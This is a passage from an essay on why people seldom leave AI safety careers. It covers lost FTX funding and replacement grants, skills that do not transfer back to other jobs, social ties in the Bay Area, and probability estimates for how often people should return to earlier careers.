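Soon after the collapse, another funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), invited applications from affected grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community around these causes. It warned that it expected to set a higher bar than before and might turn down a sizeable fraction of applications, but promised to consider the benefits of stability. Five months later a reader asked how many grants the programme had made, and nobody answered publicly.

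Open Philanthropy eventually reported that it had recommended $753,162 for the career transition plans of individual Future Fund grantees. At the $5,000 a month that Möhn had lived on, this would have supported about 25 people for six months. The grants were part of its work to grow the community of people trying to prevent global catastrophes, so they probably kept some people in the field who would otherwise have left.

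Nobody appears to have published a count of how many Future Fund grantees left AI safety. The field kept growing, but 50 people could easily have left without anyone noticing a change in its overall size. The FTX crash may have mainly hurt people trying to enter the field. In 2023 the head of a new safety organisation listed the crash among possible reasons why the field had too few employers, and described many capable applicants whom nobody could hire.

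The episode is therefore a poor test of whether people stay when they lose funding, because some of the funding was replaced. Someone could still run a better test by comparing AI safety researchers to whom the Future Fund announced grants before August 2022 with researchers who had similar grants from other funders at the time. If, for example, 30% of the FTX group and 15% of the other group had left the field by 2025, losing the money would account for roughly 15 percentage points of the FTX group's departure rate. No difference would suggest that something other than money keeps people in the field, or that replacement grants worked well.

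A future funding shock could be worse. Transformer describes a small, close-knit group of donors who fund programmes such as MATS and ARENA, a course that teaches engineering skills for safety research. If one of the largest donors changed its priorities, many people would lose their funding at once, and the remaining donors might be unable to support them all.

### Skills and credentials that do not travel back

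People may also stay because their skills become less valuable to other employers. Economists distinguish general skills, which many employers value, from specific skills, which only a few do. A trader who moves into AI safety brings programming and probability, general skills that a research team can use. Two years later, the trader has learned a good deal about how AI models misbehave, which safety employers value but trading firms have little use for, and their knowledge of the markets is out of date. Returning to trading would therefore be harder than moving into AI safety was, even if both jobs were equally attractive.

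Published research could help an outside employer judge a safety researcher, but much of the field's work appears in places outsiders don't recognise. Transformer reports that many researchers share their findings as preprints or on LessWrong, because peer review takes months and they think very powerful AI may be only a few years away. David Krueger, an AI professor, said in 2023 that one reason such researchers gave for staying out of traditional machine-learning venues was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. According to Krueger, some established academics conclude from claims on LessWrong that its users are extremely overconfident, so a long list of posts there could put some employers off.

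Researchers at AI labs may have even less to show. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. A good researcher could leave after several years with few publications while bound by a confidentiality agreement.

If poor credentials keep people from leaving the field, machine-learning engineers, whose skills outsiders can easily assess, should leave more often than people who run fellowships or develop theories of alignment. The known moves from DeepMind to trading firms fit this, because a trading firm can readily judge an AI researcher or engineering director. But those moves aren't evidence of how a bank would treat someone who had spent three years organising AI safety courses.

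Unfamiliar credentials also make it hard to get into AI safety, as the experienced professionals in the 2026 interview study found. But funders pay for fellowships and courses that give newcomers relevant work, references and contacts, while no comparable set of programmes helps a safety researcher get back into law or trading. This difference in support could make movement one-way even if employers on both sides were equally bad at judging outsiders.

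Pay also complicates moves between non-profits and businesses, because it normally draws people towards business. Sorkin's estimates suggest that low pay need not drive people out of work they value. But someone who stays for a sense of purpose looks the same in the records as someone who stays because no business will hire them.

### Friends and identity

Leaving AI safety can mean leaving most of one's friends. Transformer says it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers at their own organisation or at a frontier laboratory. Someone who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, an office used by many of the field's organisations, noticed that being there had changed which career choices seemed reasonable to them. It bothered one of their colleagues that he had picked up the gestures and speech rhythms of the people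 around him.

If these ties keep people in the field, safety workers in the Bay Area and London should leave less often than those who live far from other researchers. Möhn, who worked alone in Kagoshima, fits that prediction. But constant immersion in the Bay Area's AI safety community seems to have contributed to the resident's burnout in summer 2026. Academics also tend to befriend and marry one another, yet many still leave academia.

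Friendship probably does more to hide departures than to prevent them. In a community where people work, live and socialise together, someone who leaves the job is likely to stop seeing many of the others soon afterwards. Leavers may disappear from view most completely in the closest-knit parts of the field, where members feel most confident that they would know if anyone had left.

The best-supported of these explanations are that funding and jobs have grown and that the field selects for committed people. Both would keep departures low whether or not the work reduced the danger from AI.

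### If trials are cheap, some people should go back

The trader's other argument for switching was that people risk little by trying the field, because they can go back to their old careers and would hardly notice the difference in how they experienced their lives. If so, we should expect some people to find that the field does not suit them and go back.

People should return from long trials quite often. In the earlier example, someone who did well on a small project still had only a 40% chance of being a good fit, so about 60% of those who went on to a long trial should have returned. Even if 80% were a good fit, someone who knew ten people who had finished a trial would have only an 11% chance of knowing nobody who returned. If half were a good fit, the chance would be about 0.1%.

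One way to reconcile the two arguments is that people do go back but nobody counts them. A trader who returns to the same desk after a fellowship may not count as having joined. If one in five people goes back, an observer who would hear about every return has an 11% chance of hearing of none among ten people. If the observer hears about only half of the returns, that chance rises to 35%. If so, trials may well be as low-risk as the trader says, but the belief that nobody leaves is mistaken.

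Departures might also be rare because nearly everyone who tries the work is a good fit. People who dislike the reading or do badly on a small project can stop before they give up a job. But it would be surprising if these early stages worked so well. This explanation also fits poorly with the trader's own view that a few people have far more impact than the rest and find this out quickly, because most of the others should then quickly find out that they do not. They might still stay because they like the work, but then their staying would be evidence that AI safety is a pleasant career, not that they are doing a great deal of good.

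Finally, going back may be harder than the trader thinks. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* assumes that Alice, its fictional engineer, loses momentum as well as money for every month she is out of work. Other people could go back but cannot face it. The Canadian developer was already burned out from coding before the switch, so an open offer from an old employer might not have been much comfort. In either case, people give up more by trying the switch than the trader estimates.

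The two arguments therefore weaken each other. A trial carries little risk if people who are a poor fit can easily go back, but the easier that is, the stranger it is that nobody seems to have done it. In the earlier illustration, a trial stopped being worthwhile once the chance of regaining an equivalent job fell below 62.5%. If nobody has gone back, that would be a reason to worry that the real chance is lower.

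Some returns to earlier careers have probably gone uncounted. Kidd's figures imply that about 80 MATS alumni work outside AI safety, and it would be odd if none of them had gone back. MATS could ask these alumni what they did before the fellowship, whether they tried to return to it, how long that took, and whether the job they got was as good as the one they had left.
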